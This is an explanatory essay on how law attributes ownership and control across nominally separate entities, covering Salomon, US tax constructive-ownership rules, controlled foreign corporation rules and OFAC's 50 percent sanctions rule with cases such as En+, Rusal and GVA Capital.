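# How law attributes control across nominally separate entities, and whether its tests could apply to AI systems

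## Why the law looks behind separate entities

Many legal limits apply to a "person", which in law can be a company as well as a human being. A company's rules may cap the shares that any one person can hold, and a sanctions order may freeze one person's property. Because people can create new companies, someone who wants to escape a limit can spread shares, votes or conduct over companies, relatives, trusts and friends, so that each stays within it. Legislatures and courts respond with attribution, which means counting what one entity holds or does as another's. Attribution often relies on look-through, which means ignoring an intermediate entity and asking who owns or controls it. Tax, sanctions, takeover and competition law have each developed tests for attribution. A similar problem may arise with AI systems, because one system can run as many copies at once and can direct other AI agents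 to do parts of a task.

### Separate personality and limited liability

A company with separate legal personality owns its property, makes its contracts and owes its debts in its own name. Limited liability is a further rule, under which shareholders risk only what they have paid, or still owe, for their shares. Companies today usually have both, but *The Fallacy of Complete Corporate Separateness* (Pargendler, 2024) points out that many early corporations had no limited liability.

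For both ideas, lawyers in the English tradition usually cite the House of Lords' decision in *Salomon v. Salomon & Co Ltd*, decided in November 1896 and reported in 1897. Aron Salomon had traded as a boot manufacturer in London for over thirty years. In 1892 he sold the business, which was then solvent, to a new company. The Companies Act 1862 required seven members with at least one share each, so his wife, a daughter and four sons took one share apiece, while he ended up with 20,001 of the 20,007 shares. The company paid £10,000 of the purchase price in debentures, a form of secured debt that ranks ahead of ordinary creditors. The boot trade then slumped, there was a series of strikes, and the company soon went into liquidation. About £1,055 would remain after an outside lender was paid. Salomon claimed that sum under his debentures, which left nothing for unsecured creditors, who were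 owed £7,733.

The liquidator first tried to undo the sale as a fraud. When that failed, the trial judge suggested that the company had merely been Salomon's agent, so Salomon had to cover its debts. The Court of Appeal also held him liable, because it considered the arrangement a scheme contrary to the true intent of the Act. The House of Lords rejected all of these arguments. Lord Halsbury reasoned that if the company existed in law, it owned the business, not Salomon, and if it did not exist, it could not have been his agent. Lord Macnaghten held that the company was "a different person altogether" from its members, even if the same people managed the business and took the profits as before. Lord Herschell added that creditors could have checked the register and seen that one man held nearly all the shares.

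One appeal judge had read the Act's requirement of seven members to mean seven independent people with minds of their own. Halsbury asked how independent they would have to be and found no answer in the statute. Macnaghten observed that in almost every new company "clerks or friends" made up the number at the promoter's request. Herschell conceded that Parliament might have required each member to hold a substantial interest if it had foreseen such companies. But the Act contained no such requirement, and the judges declined to add one themselves.

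### A 30 percent cap and an investor who wants 45

Pargendler (2020), in *The Corporation as a Nexus for Regulation*, distinguishes two kinds of separation that a company provides. Asset partitioning keeps the company's property and debts apart from those of its shareholders. Regulatory partitioning does the same for other legal duties, penalties and characteristics. If Alice, an entrepreneur who owns a few Apple shares, agrees not to compete with someone, Apple can still compete with that person. If a conviction bars Alice from government contracts, Apple can still bid for them. A firm with thousands of changing shareholders could hardly operate without this separation. But it also lets a person with a legal disadvantage act through a company that lacks it. Pargendler's *Regulatory Partitioning as a Key Function of Corporate Personality* (2021) describes such arbitrage, in tax and regulation,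 as a major reason why people form companies.

Suppose a rule bars anyone from holding more than 30 percent of a company's shares, and an investor wants 45 percent. She places 15 percent with her sister, 15 percent with a company she partly owns, and 15 percent with a friend who votes as she asks. Each of them holds half the permitted maximum. The investor's name is not on the share register, so on a literal reading she holds nothing.

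Two helpers with 22.5 percent each would have been enough to get under the cap. Using three makes her harder to catch, because an authority that ties only two of the blocks to her reaches exactly 30 percent, which the rule allows. It has to prove all three links, so its case fails if it cannot prove the hardest one.

The links differ in kind. The investor's kinship with her sister is easy to prove, but it is weak evidence that the sister follows her instructions. Her stake in the company can be measured, but that doesn't settle how much of the company's block should count as hers. If she owns 40 percent of the company, a rule could assign her all of its 15 points, none of them, or 40 percent, which is 6. With the other two blocks, her total would be 45, 30 or 36 percent, and only 30 percent would be lawful. Her link to the friend consists only of conduct, and the only evidence of it may be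 a telephone call.

### Four operations

Lawmakers and courts can reach the investor in four ways, which legal writing has often run together.

The mildest approach is aggregation, which means adding up several persons' holdings before comparing them with a threshold. The sister, the company and the friend remain separate owners and keep their dividends, but the law adds their holdings of 15 each and compares the total of 45 with the cap of 30.

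Treating a group as one unit goes further. The rule then applies to the investor's company and any subsidiaries as a single actor, so an authority can look at the conduct, turnover or profits of the whole group. This can work in the group's favour. Pargendler cites a 1984 decision in which the US Supreme Court held that a parent and its wholly owned subsidiary cannot conspire with each other under antitrust law, because a conspiracy requires at least two separate actors.

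A court can also treat a company as if it did not exist. The best-known form is veil piercing, in which courts make shareholders pay a company's debts. Pargendler gives a related English example from 1962 that did not involve debts. A man agreed to sell a property, changed his mind, and transferred it to a new company he owned so that no court could order him to hand it over. The court called the company "a device and a sham" and required it to honor his agreement.

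When the law disregards a transaction, it cancels the transaction's legal effect but still recognizes each person involved. If an authority ignores the transfer of shares to the friend, the shares still belong to the investor. General anti-avoidance rules in tax law work this way, and the liquidator tried to do the same to Salomon's sale.

Treating two entities as one has different practical consequences from attributing one's acts to the other. Winship (2015), in *Corporate Law and the Reach of Courts*, examines this difference in disputes over whether an American court may hear a case against a parent company because of what its subsidiary does locally. Some courts ask whether parent and subsidiary are so intertwined that they are really one company. Others accept that they are two and ask whether the subsidiary's local activities should count as the parent's. Winship argues that company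 law has doctrines for deciding when two companies are one, but generally does not settle when a company should answer for the acts of a separate company, which depends on how much control makes that fair.

### Rules, standards and the pull of a known number

A legislature must also specify when its chosen operation applies. A bright-line rule ties the outcome to a fixed number or fact. For example, shares held by a company count as an investor's if she owns at least 50 percent of that company. A standard calls for judgement on all the facts, such as whether she has decisive influence over the company. In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) argues that lawmakers give a rule its content before people act, whereas a standard gets much of its content afterwards, when an adjudicator applies it to what they did.

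The timing determines who bears the costs. Rules typically cost more to write, because someone has to work out the details in advance. Standards tend to cost more to follow, since each person must guess how a court will see the facts, and more to apply, since the court must then examine them. Let R and S be the costs of writing the rule and the standard, and let r and s be the costs of following and applying each of them in a single case. Over n cases the rule is cheaper in total if

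R + nr < S + ns, that is, if n > (R − S) / (s − r).

If a rule costs 1,000 units to write and 1 per case, and a standard costs 100 to write and 10 per case, the rule is cheaper after 100 cases. By this reasoning, a rule suits ordinary shareholdings, which many investors must check, and a standard suits rare and varied arrangements.

Kaplow treats this choice as separate from how detailed a law should be. A rule can be detailed, for example by listing the relatives whose shares count and including sisters but not cousins. Each refinement can bring the rule closer to its purpose, but it also takes more work to draft.

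The comparison of costs leaves out evasion. Kaplow argues that people are more likely to conform to a rule because they can easily work out what it requires. The same clarity helps anyone who wants to comply only with the wording. An investor who knows that owning 50 percent of a company triggers attribution can take 49.9 percent. She avoids the legal consequence but keeps almost the same influence, particularly if many small holders own the other shares, and her lawyer can confirm in advance that the plan works. Salomon's company met a known numerical requirement in much the same way, with six relatives holding one share each. A standard offers no safe figure, so anyone trying to avoid it has to keep some distance from the line. People with no wish to avoid anything have to do the same, and they may pay for advice or abandon harmless deals. Some laws take a middle course with a rebuttable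 presumption, a conclusion that holds on certain facts unless the other side disproves it. The sister's shares might count as the investor's unless the sisters show that they decide separately.

### Overreach and underreach

An attribution test can overreach, by joining entities that are in fact independent, or underreach, by missing entities that someone does control. A rule that always adds siblings' holdings together overreaches when two sisters have not spoken for years and vote against each other. If a friend votes as asked and nobody can prove it, the test underreaches. Adding more relatives to the list reduces underreach but increases overreach.

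*Daimler AG v. Bauman*, the 2014 decision at the centre of Winship's article, involved a test that was almost bound to reach too far. Argentine plaintiffs sued the German carmaker in California over the alleged acts of its Argentine subsidiary. They based jurisdiction on Daimler's American distributor, which sold cars in the state. The appeals court treated the distributor's presence as Daimler's because the distributor's work was so important that Daimler would have done it itself if the distributor had not existed. The Supreme Court objected that this reasoning always leads to jurisdiction, since a company would presumably find another way to do anything a subsidiary does for it.

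The U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Dewberry Group, Inc. v. Dewberry Engineers Inc.* (2025) illustrates the risk of underreach. Dewberry Group had infringed the trademark of an unrelated firm, Dewberry Engineers. The Group served about 30 property companies that had the same owner, apparently charging them less than the market rate. It had reported losses for decades, while the property companies earned tens of millions of dollars. The trial court treated the Group and the property companies as a single entity and awarded nearly $43 million. The appeals court agreed, fearing that any other result would give businesses a "blueprint" for sheltering infringement behind corporate formalities. The Supreme Court unanimously vacated the award because the statute allows recovery of the "defendant's profits", and Dewberry Engineers had sued only the Group.

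The trial court's method was also flawed, because it counted all the real-estate profits of the companies that owned the buildings. The U.S. Supreme Court thought it implausible that every dollar was really the Group's gain. Counting only the Group's profits gave zero, while including the other companies' profits gave $43 million, and the true figure probably lay in between. The Court left open whether judges may look behind a defendant's accounts to find it. Justice Sotomayor, concurring, wrote that corporate separateness does not prevent courts from considering economic realities.

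Overreach is also easier to observe. If an authority wrongly adds a sister's shares to the investor's, she has a reason to complain and perhaps to sue. The friend and the investor have good reason to keep quiet about underreach, so court records probably understate it.

### Is separateness the default?

On one view, separateness is the default throughout the law, and courts look behind it only in exceptional cases such as fraud. The U.S. Supreme Court described this default as "long settled" in American corporate law, even for companies with a common owner. *Theories of Corporate Groups* (Harper Ho, 2012) reports that separate legal personality is recognized almost everywhere, although most major public corporations belong to groups of hundreds or even thousands of companies.

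Pargendler holds that this view depends on confusing two meanings of "separate". A company is distinct from its shareholders, with rights and duties of its own. It does not follow that the company is insulated from them, so that nothing about them can affect its legal position. Individual people are also distinct from one another, yet employers answer for their employees' wrongs, and conflict-of-interest rules often do not treat spouses as independent of each other. On this account, how far a company shields the people behind it is a policy choice, which lawmakers can make differently for debts, nationality, taxes or votes.

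She has strong historical evidence that courts have long looked behind separate entities, even where there was no fraud. In 1809 the US Supreme Court looked to the citizenship of a bank's members to decide whether federal courts could hear its case, an approach it gave up in 1844. During the First World War, Britain's highest court treated a company registered in Britain but under German control as German when applying a ban on wartime trading. The judges accepted the earlier House of Lords ruling on Salomon's company, but that ruling settled who owed the company's debts, while the wartime ban concerned who controlled a company.

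Legal systems also do not seem to treat companies as equally separate for every purpose. Pargendler's *The New Corporate Law of Corporate Groups* (2023) finds no direct correlation between how willing a country is to make shareholders pay company debts and how willing it is to extend shareholders' rights into the companies their company controls. Harper Ho likewise concludes that whether the law looks at the single company or the whole group should depend on the policy aims of each area of law.

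Examples of this kind show that look-through is common, but not how often courts grant it when a statute does not address it. On that question, the Dewberry decision supports the default view. The lower courts had relied on the trademark statute's purpose of preventing unjust enrichment, but the justices held that this did not permit courts to ignore the boundary between companies. The two positions are compatible if courts start from separateness and the purpose of a rule is a reason for lawmakers to depart from it. For the 30 percent cap, a regulator would therefore be safer writing into the rule whose shares count as whose than relying on judges to see through the sister, the company and the friend.

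## Counting shares owned through relatives and companies in US tax law

American tax law specifies in advance when one owner's shares count as another's, mostly through lists of relatives and fixed percentages. The main rules are in section 318 of the Internal Revenue Code, *Constructive ownership of stock*, which applies only where another tax provision expressly adopts it. One such provision covers redemptions, in which a company buys back its own shares. The seller's tax depends partly on how much of the company she still owns. If her husband's shares didn't count as hers, she could appear to have given up her interest in the company while he kept a majority.

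### The links in section 318

Under the family rule, a person constructively owns the shares of a spouse, children, grandchildren and parents, unless the spouses are separated by court decree, in which case neither constructively owns the other's shares. A grandmother constructively owns her grandson's shares, but he does not constructively own hers. Brothers and sisters do not constructively own each other's shares.

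The law also treats the people behind an entity as owning the shares it holds in other companies, in proportion to their interests. A partner with 10 percent of a partnership counts as owning 10 percent of the partnership's shares in other companies, and a trust beneficiary's fraction depends on the actuarial value of the interest. For corporations, the rule applies only to shareholders who own at least 50 percent of the corporation by value.

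Downward attribution, from owners to their entities, is all or nothing. A partnership is treated as owning every share that any partner owns, even a partner with a 1 percent interest. A corporation is treated as owning every share that belongs to a shareholder who holds at least 50 percent of the corporation. A trust is treated as owning its beneficiaries' shares, except those of a beneficiary whose interest is contingent and worth 5 percent or less of the trust's property.

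Section 318 treats anyone with an option to buy shares as already owning them, and an option on an option has the same effect. The Treasury regulation *Constructive ownership as actual ownership; exceptions* (2010) gives an example in which A and B each own 50 of a company's 100 shares. A has an option on 25 of B's shares and an option to acquire an option on the other 25, so A is treated as owning all 100.

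Shares owned constructively generally count as actually owned when the rules are applied again, so attribution can form chains. Two rules limit these chains. Shares attributed to someone through one family link cannot be attributed again through another, so a woman's shares can be attributed to her husband but not then to his mother. Since 1964 the tax code has also barred sideways attribution, in which shares are attributed from one owner to an entity and then to a different owner. Options weaken both limits. If a father has an option on his daughter's shares, he is treated as owning them under the option rule instead of the family rule, so they can then be attributed to his son. If a trust has an option to buy one beneficiary's shares, the Code of Federal Regulations attributes part of them to the other beneficiaries.

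### A chain with numbers

Suppose a company, Target, has 100 shares, and a corporation, Alpha, owns 40 of them. Ruth owns 60 percent of Alpha, and Omar, who is not related to her, owns the other 40 percent. Ruth's son Sam owns half of another corporation, Beta, and Priya, who is not related to any of them, owns the other half.

| Person or company | Link | Target shares that count |
|---|---|---|
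| Ruth | Owns 60 percent of Alpha | 24 (60 percent of 40) |
| Omar | Owns 40 percent of Alpha, below the threshold | 0 |
| Sam | Ruth's son | 24 |
| Sam's wife | Would need a second family link | 0 |
| Beta | Sam owns 50 percent of it | 24 |
| Priya | Owns the rest of Beta, but the sideways bar applies | 0 (12 without the bar) |

The same 24 shares count for Ruth, for Sam and for Beta, because the law counts shares separately for each person or company and the totals need not add up to 100. If Ruth's stake in Alpha fell by one percentage point, her total would fall by only 0.4 of a share, but if Sam's stake in Beta fell by one point, none of the 24 shares would count for Beta. The sanctions rule on 50 percent ownership does not multiply percentages at all.

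Other parts of the code count different relatives. Section 267 of the Internal Revenue Code, *Losses, expenses, and interest with respect to transactions between related taxpayers*, denies a deduction for losses on sales between related persons. This prevents someone from deducting a loss on a share sold to a brother while the share stays in the family. The section counts brothers and sisters of the whole or half blood, along with spouses, ancestors and descendants. It also attributes shares owned by a corporation to all the corporation's shareholders in proportion to their holdings, with no 50 percent threshold.

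For the investor who faces a 30 percent cap, the count depends on which list applies. Her sister, a company in which she has a 40 percent stake, and a friend each hold 15 percent. Under section 318 she is treated as owning nothing, because sisters do not count, her stake in the company is too small and the friend is not a relative. Under section 267 she is treated as owning 21 percent, 15 through her sister and 6 through the company. Both totals are below the cap. An option to buy the friend's shares would add 15 percentage points under section 318, but the friend's promise to vote as she asks would add nothing.

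### Controlled groups and identical ownership

Section 1563 of the Internal Revenue Code, *Definitions and special rules*, uses constructive ownership to decide which corporations form a single group. Businesses once had a strong tax incentive to split into several corporations. In 1973 and 1974, each corporation's first $25,000 of earnings was exempt from a federal surtax. A business that earned $100,000 in one corporation paid the surtax on $75,000, but one that split the same earnings equally among four corporations paid none. In 1978 Congress replaced the exemption with graduated rates. *Supreme Court's Higher Standard of Review Invalidates Treas. Reg. 1.1563-1(a)(3)*, a law review note, explains that these rates taxed a corporation's first $100,000 more lightly, so splitting still reduced a business's tax.

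Until 1964 the tax authorities had to examine why a taxpayer had used several corporations. Congress then adopted a mechanical test. If one person owned at least 80 percent of each corporation, the corporations formed a "brother-sister" group and shared one exemption. Two equal partners could avoid this, since neither owned 80 percent of any corporation. In 1969 Congress therefore extended the test to groups of up to five people who together owned at least 80 percent of each corporation. They also had to own more than 50 percent of each, counting each person's stake only to the extent that it was identical in every corporation.

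To calculate identical ownership, take each person's smallest holding in any of the corporations and add these figures up. For two corporations, where person i holds aᵢ percent of one and bᵢ percent of the other, the formula is

identical ownership = Σ min(aᵢ, bᵢ).

Suppose A holds 60 percent of one company and 30 percent of another, while B holds the other 40 and 70 percent. A's smaller holding is 30 percent and B's is 40, so identical ownership is 70 percent and the companies form a group. If A instead held 90 and 10 percent and B held 10 and 90, they would still own all of both companies, but identical ownership would be only 20 percent because each company would mostly belong to a different person. The Treasury told Congress that the identical ownership requirement would limit the test to corporations whose owners ran them as one enterprise.

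Section 1563 also has its own attribution list, which attributes fewer shares between family members. A child's shares count as a parent's until the child turns 21. After that, they count only if the parent already owns more than half of the corporation. A wife's shares do not count as her husband's if he owns none directly, takes no part in the business and cannot restrict her right to sell, and if no more than half of the corporation's income is passive, such as rent or dividends. Couples with separate businesses can therefore have them treated as separate without asking an official to judge how independent they are.

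In *United States v. Vogel Fertilizer Co.* (1982), the U.S. Supreme Court settled a dispute over the wording of the 80 percent requirement. Arthur Vogel owned 77.49 percent of a fertilizer company, and Richard Crain, who was not related to him, owned the other 22.51 percent. Vogel also had 87.5 percent of the votes in a popcorn company, in which Crain owned nothing. Vogel's identical ownership across the two companies was 77.49 percent, well above 50 percent. But he owned less than 80 percent of the fertilizer company, so the 80 percent requirement was met only if Crain's shares counted too. A Treasury regulation counted them, because it allowed the five or fewer people to reach 80 percent "singly or in combination".

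By seven votes to two, the justices held the regulation invalid. They read the statute to count only people who owned stock in every company in the group. In their view, Congress wanted to find companies with the same owners, and Crain's stake had no bearing on whether Vogel's two companies were really one. The government objected that the outcome could then depend on whether Crain owned a single share of the popcorn company. The majority replied that under any mechanical test, a small difference can change the result. It added that owning even one share ensured that an investor knew about the other company, so the tax consequences could not come as a surprise. The dissenters thought that the 50 percent requirement already tested for common owners and that the statute was ambiguous enough for the Court to defer to the tax authorities.

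The majority's reading missed some companies that were under common control. Vogel could outvote everyone else in both companies, and an owner in his position could keep two exemptions by selling slightly more than 20 percent of one company to an outsider. In 2004 Congress dropped the 80 percent requirement for dividing tax brackets but kept it for other laws that use the definition. Vogel's companies would have been a group under the remaining requirement. In 2017 Congress abolished the low corporate brackets. The only limit that Section 1561 of the Internal Revenue Code now places on a group is a single $250,000 amount in the accumulated earnings credit, an allowance for profits that a company retains.

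### Giving votes to friendly shareholders

The family lists and percentages leave out friends, and American companies with foreign subsidiaries tried to use this gap after 1962. A law passed that year taxed US shareholders on certain income of a "controlled foreign corporation" even if it paid them no dividend. A US shareholder is an American person or company that holds at least 10 percent of the foreign corporation. At the time, the corporation was "controlled" if such shareholders together held more than 50 percent of the votes. A parent could try to escape the tax by giving exactly half of the votes to foreigners, which tax lawyers call decontrol.

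Garlock, an American maker of gaskets and seals, did this with its Panamanian sales subsidiary. In December 1962 its president proposed that the subsidiary issue preferred shares with half the votes and an 8 percent dividend. In *Garlock, Inc. v. Commissioner of Internal Revenue* (1973), the Second Circuit quoted the president's report, which called for investors abroad who would "understand our motives" and vote the same way as Garlock. According to the Tax Court's earlier opinion, the report described these investors as having no interest in voting independently of Garlock.

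Under a Treasury regulation, the votes of another class of shares did not count if its holders had a much larger share of the votes than of the earnings, they did not vote independently, and a principal purpose of the arrangement was to avoid the tax. The Second Circuit found that all three conditions were met. The preferred holders had half the votes but received only $8,000 a year, which was never more than 16 percent of profits. Garlock's officers always held a majority of the board seats. After a year, the preferred holders could also make the subsidiary buy back their shares at the original price, so they had little reason to care how Garlock ran it.

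The court called the investors' voting power "illusory" and upheld the tax. Garlock had argued that the statute contained a plain numerical test, which it had passed. The judges held that "voting power" could mean real power instead of a count of votes. They did not need the broader economic substance doctrine, under which courts ignore transactions that change little besides a tax bill. The same appeals court rejected another arrangement with a 50–50 split of votes in *Kraus v. Commissioner of Internal Revenue* the next year.

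The U.S. Tax Court reached the opposite result in *CCA, Inc. v. Commissioner* (1975). Controls Company of America had issued preferred shares with half the votes in its Swiss subsidiary, and the court accepted that it did so to escape the tax. But the preferred holders chose five of the subsidiary's ten board members, and the parent had deliberately provided no way to break a tie. Any two of their representatives could sign contracts that bound the subsidiary. They also voted on dividends, including those on the parent's own shares, and questioned management at meetings. The parent had no right to buy back the preferred shares. Before issuing them, it had moved the group's foreign factories to a wholly owned Dutch company. The court took this as a sign that the parent saw the new shareholders as a threat to its control.

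Both companies wanted the same tax result and gave away the same share of the votes, but only the Swiss subsidiary's preferred holders could block the parent. The Tax Court relied on their ability to do so and cited no occasion when they had done it. Some evidence suggested that the parent still had control. A lawyer from the parent's law firm voted one investor's shares by proxy three times, and a fixed 6 percent dividend gave the holders only a limited stake in the subsidiary's success. Garlock's case was easier to decide because its president had written the plan down. If the same understanding had been unwritten, the government would have had to prove it from the board's composition, the dividends and the voting record.

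Congress later made it harder to avoid controlled status by giving away half the votes. Under section 957 of the Internal Revenue Code, *Controlled foreign corporations; United States persons*, a foreign corporation is now controlled if US shareholders own more than half of either its votes or its value. The preferred investors in the Swiss company had paid less than half of its net worth for their shares, so a value test might well have treated the company as controlled.

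### How a US subsidiary came to "own" its foreign sister

The rules on foreign subsidiaries use section 318 with changes. Under section 958 of the Internal Revenue Code, *Rules for determining stock ownership*, upward attribution applies to shareholders who own at least 10 percent of a corporation, rather than 50 percent. Until 2017, section 958(b)(4) prevented downward attribution from a foreign person to a US person.

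Strangely, without that bar, a foreign company can count as a controlled foreign corporation even if no American has put money into its group. Suppose a foreign parent owns all of a US subsidiary and all of a foreign sister company. The US subsidiary owns no shares in its sister. But because the parent owns more than 50 percent of the US subsidiary, downward attribution treats the subsidiary as owning all the shares the parent owns. In an example in the Tax Stringer, a publication for New York accountants, the US subsidiary constructively owns 100 percent of its foreign sister. The sister is therefore a controlled foreign corporation.

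In the 2017 Tax Cuts and Jobs Act, Congress removed the bar on treating a US subsidiary as the owner of shares held by its foreign parent. It did so to stop another form of decontrol, in which the parent could take 51 percent of a foreign company that the subsidiary had owned outright. The subsidiary would keep 49 percent, and the company would no longer count as controlled. After the change, the parent's 51 percent was attributed to the subsidiary, so the company still counted as controlled.

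The repeal also affected groups that had never tried this. Withum's *International Tax Provisions Included in The One Big Beautiful Bill Act* reports that it gave many US subsidiaries constructive stakes in their sister companies and triggered filings on Form 5471, an information return about foreign corporations. In the example above, the US subsidiary would have to report on its sister but would owe no tax on the sister's income, because the tax is based on shares that a person owns directly or through foreign entities.

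An outside investor, such as an American who owned 10 percent of the foreign parent, could fare worse. Before 2017 US shareholders had only 10 percent of the foreign sister, so it was not controlled. After the repeal the sister counted as controlled, and if it earned $1 million of the relevant income, the investor had to report $100,000 of it even without receiving a dividend. Plante Moran's *Section 958* (2023) warned that many investors owned stock in controlled foreign corporations without knowing it, and that the change seemed to go further than Congress intended. The majority in the Vogel case had wanted to avoid this kind of surprise.

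Congress restored the bar in section 958(b)(4) in the tax act of July 4, 2025. Jenn (2025), in *Understanding New Code Sec. 951B and When It Matters*, calls this one of the clearest cases of Congress back-tracking on the 2017 law. Ibrahim and Shen (2026), in *The new CFC tax landscape after OBBBA*, describe it as one of two key changes. The other is section 951B, which Baker McKenzie's *Repeal of the Repeal* (2025) presents as a narrower answer to the concerns behind the 2017 repeal.

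Section 951B keeps downward attribution but applies it to fewer people. According to PolicyRisk's *Title 26, §951B*, it covers a "foreign controlled United States shareholder", an American person or company that owns more than 50 percent of a foreign corporation once downward attribution is included. The ordinary threshold is 10 percent. If such shareholders own more than half of a foreign corporation that would not otherwise count as controlled, the corporation becomes a "foreign controlled foreign corporation". The shareholders then face the usual rules for taxing a foreign subsidiary's undistributed income, according to A&O Shearman's *Budget reconciliation bill signed into law*.

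A US subsidiary that kept 49 percent of a foreign company after its foreign parent took 51 percent is now treated as owning 100 percent for this test, and it owes tax on the 49 percent it actually owns. The American with 10 percent of the foreign parent is far below the new threshold and escapes the tax. Congress removed much of the overreach without reopening the original loophole, though each group must now apply two ownership tests. EY (2025) expected private businesses to welcome the restored bar but noted that section 951B makes the analysis more complex.

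## The 50 percent rule in US sanctions and how owners restructure around it

American financial sanctions use a much shorter ownership test than the tax code, with a single percentage and no list of relatives. The Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), part of the US Treasury, lists people and companies whose property Americans must freeze, or "block". A listed person could otherwise easily keep trading through unlisted companies, so OFAC's *Revised Guidance on Entities* (2014) treats any entity as blocked if blocked persons own 50 percent or more of it, directly or indirectly. Americans generally may not deal with such an entity without permission, even if it is not listed itself.

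Under the guidance, OFAC adds together the stakes of all blocked persons, even if they are unconnected. OFAC had published a 50 percent threshold in February 2008, but according to White & Case's *OFAC Issues Revised Guidance*, it informally advised until August 2014 that smaller stakes were not added together. If two blocked businessmen owned 30 and 25 percent of a shipping company, Americans could deal with the company before the change but not after it.

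Under most sanctions programs, control alone does not make a company blocked. If a blocked person owns 20 percent of a company and chooses all its managers, the 50 percent rule still does not block the company. OFAC advises caution with such companies because it may list them later and because Americans are barred from dealing with a blocked person even indirectly.

### How the percentages work in a chain

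OFAC's published examples show how the rule treats indirect ownership. If a blocked person owns 50 percent of company A, and A owns 50 percent of company B, both companies are blocked. In another example, the blocked person owns 25 percent of A and 25 percent of B, A and B each own 50 percent of a third company, C, and none of the three is blocked.

The blocked person has the same economic interest at the end of both chains, a quarter of the last company. The results differ because the rule applies a 50 percent test at each link instead of multiplying the stakes. If blocked persons own at least half of a company, its whole stake in the next one counts; otherwise, none of it does.

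A small sale can therefore unblock several companies. Suppose the blocked person owns 50 percent of A and 10 percent of B, and A owns another 40 percent of B. A is blocked, and so is B, because the two stakes in B add up to 50 percent. If the blocked person sells one percentage point of A to an outsider, A is no longer blocked, so its 40 percent of B no longer counts toward the threshold and B is unblocked too.

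If the investor who spread 45 percent of a company's shares over three helpers were a blocked person, this rule would count at most one helper's shares as hers. It would not count her sister's shares or those held by the company in which she has a 40 percent stake. It would count her friend's shares only if the friend was a nominee, because the investor would then already own them.

### En+ and Rusal

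The best-known restructuring under US sanctions involved companies that OFAC had listed by name. On April 6, 2018, it listed the Russian businessman Oleg Deripaska and several of his companies, including the energy and metals group En+ and the aluminium producer Rusal. Deripaska owned about 70 percent of En+, which owned 48.13 percent of Rusal. Aluminium prices jumped, and OFAC repeatedly postponed the deadline for customers to stop dealing with the companies. It removed En+ and Rusal from the list on January 27, 2019, after a restructuring, but kept Deripaska on it.

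| Holding | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Deripaska's share of En+ | About 70 percent | 44.95 percent |
| En+'s share of Rusal | 48.13 percent | 56.88 percent |

En+'s share of Rusal rose because the commodities trader Glencore exchanged its 8.75 percent of Rusal for shares in En+. If En+ had still been blocked, this increase could have caused Rusal to be blocked too under the 50 percent rule. Because Deripaska owned less than half of En+, neither company met the rule's ownership test for blocking.

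A company that OFAC has listed by name is not freed from sanctions just because a sanctioned owner's stake falls below 50 percent, so the Treasury could ask for more than the rule requires. Deripaska agreed to cast no more than 35 percent of the votes in En+ and to let independent trustees vote the rest of his shares. En+ accepted a board with a majority of independent directors. Many members of Congress still thought the terms too weak, partly because Deripaska remained the largest shareholder. The House voted 362 to 53 against lifting the sanctions. In the Senate, 57 members wanted to block the deal, but they needed 60.

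### Transfers to wives, children and trusts

When Western governments sanctioned many more Russian businessmen in 2022, some moved property to relatives instead of selling it. Andrey Melnichenko had been the beneficiary of a trust that owned 90 percent of the fertilizer producer EuroChem. His wife replaced him as beneficiary on March 8, 2022, which reduced his interest on paper to zero, and the European Union sanctioned him the next day. Alexey Mordashov held 34 percent of the travel company TUI. On the day the EU sanctioned him, about 30 of those 34 percentage points went to an offshore company that his wife controlled.

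OFAC's *Guidance on Sham Transactions and Sanctions Evasion* (2026) describes similar moves by people under American sanctions. One blocked oligarch gave his private jet to a trust whose only beneficiary was his wife, and kept flying in it. Vladimir Potanin, one of the richest people in Russia, transferred a Cypriot company to four foundations in Liechtenstein, one for each of his young children. The United States sanctioned Potanin in December 2022 but did not list the company and the foundations until June 2024.

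The 50 percent rule does not attribute a child's property to a parent, so an authority has two ways to respond when an owner transfers property to a relative or a new entity. It can list the recipient by name, as the EU did with Melnichenko's wife in June 2022. Anyone who checks the list can then see that the recipient is sanctioned, but the property may move again before the listing. The authority can instead decide that the transfer never ended the first owner's interest, so the property was blocked all along. OFAC did this with Potanin's foundations and stopped their money from passing through American banks before it listed them.

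These cases are weak evidence of how often such transfers are shams, because they became public only after an authority or a journalist found the connection. The record leaves out owners who really gave up their property, since OFAC has nothing to punish, and nominees whom nobody has found. The timing of a transfer does not show whether it was real, since an owner who expects sanctions has reason to hurry either a real sale or a false one.

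### GVA Capital and the investor's nephew

A penalty of almost $216 million against GVA Capital, a San Francisco venture capital firm, shows what it can take to prove that someone is acting for a blocked owner. According to OFAC (2025), GVA's senior managers flew to France twice in 2016 to interest Suleiman Kerimov, a Russian billionaire, in shares of an American company. On the second visit they stayed with him for several days and showed him prototypes. He agreed to invest, and GVA then dealt with his nephew, Nariman Gadzhiev, who passed on instructions from "the Investor". The $20 million investment came from Prosperity Investments, a Guernsey partnership that a Delaware trust owned through another company.

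OFAC sanctioned Kerimov in April 2018. GVA asked for a legal opinion, which concluded that Prosperity was not blocked because no listed person nominally owned half of it. OFAC called this conclusion wrong because Kerimov kept a property interest in the trust. The opinion also warned GVA that no sale of the shares could involve Kerimov, directly or indirectly.

GVA continued to consult the nephew, Gadzhiev. In 2019 it tried to sell the investment for $20 million, which formally required the approval of the trust's American fiduciary. GVA sent the terms to Gadzhiev first and asked him to help get a decision from the fiduciary. It tried again to sell in 2020 and planned to distribute the shares in 2021. None of these plans went through, and the only completed transaction was a 2018 transfer between two companies that both belonged to the trust.

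OFAC valued these four transactions at $18.5 million, $20 million, $50 million and $18.5 million, for a total of $107 million. It imposed the legal maximum penalty of twice that total, $214 million. It added about $2 million because GVA had produced 173 documents in response to a subpoena, certified that the response was complete, and then produced about 1,300 more two years later.

OFAC had unusually good evidence. It could show that GVA had met with Kerimov himself, and GVA had stated in a 2023 court filing that Kerimov "installed" his nephew to manage the investment. OFAC would have found it much harder to penalize a firm for knowing evasion if the firm had met only the nephew and had never heard whose money it was. The Garlock case had similar evidence, because the company's president had written down why it wanted friendly shareholders.

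### Does the bright line still hold?

Several law firms think OFAC has since weakened its own rule. Its 2026 advisory lists signs that a transfer may be a sham, such as a price below market value, a recipient who is a relative, a date close to the sanctions, or a former owner who still uses or manages the property. None is decisive, alone or in combination, and OFAC tells firms to consider all the circumstances. The advisory therefore adds a standard alongside a bright-line rule that many firms had relied on.

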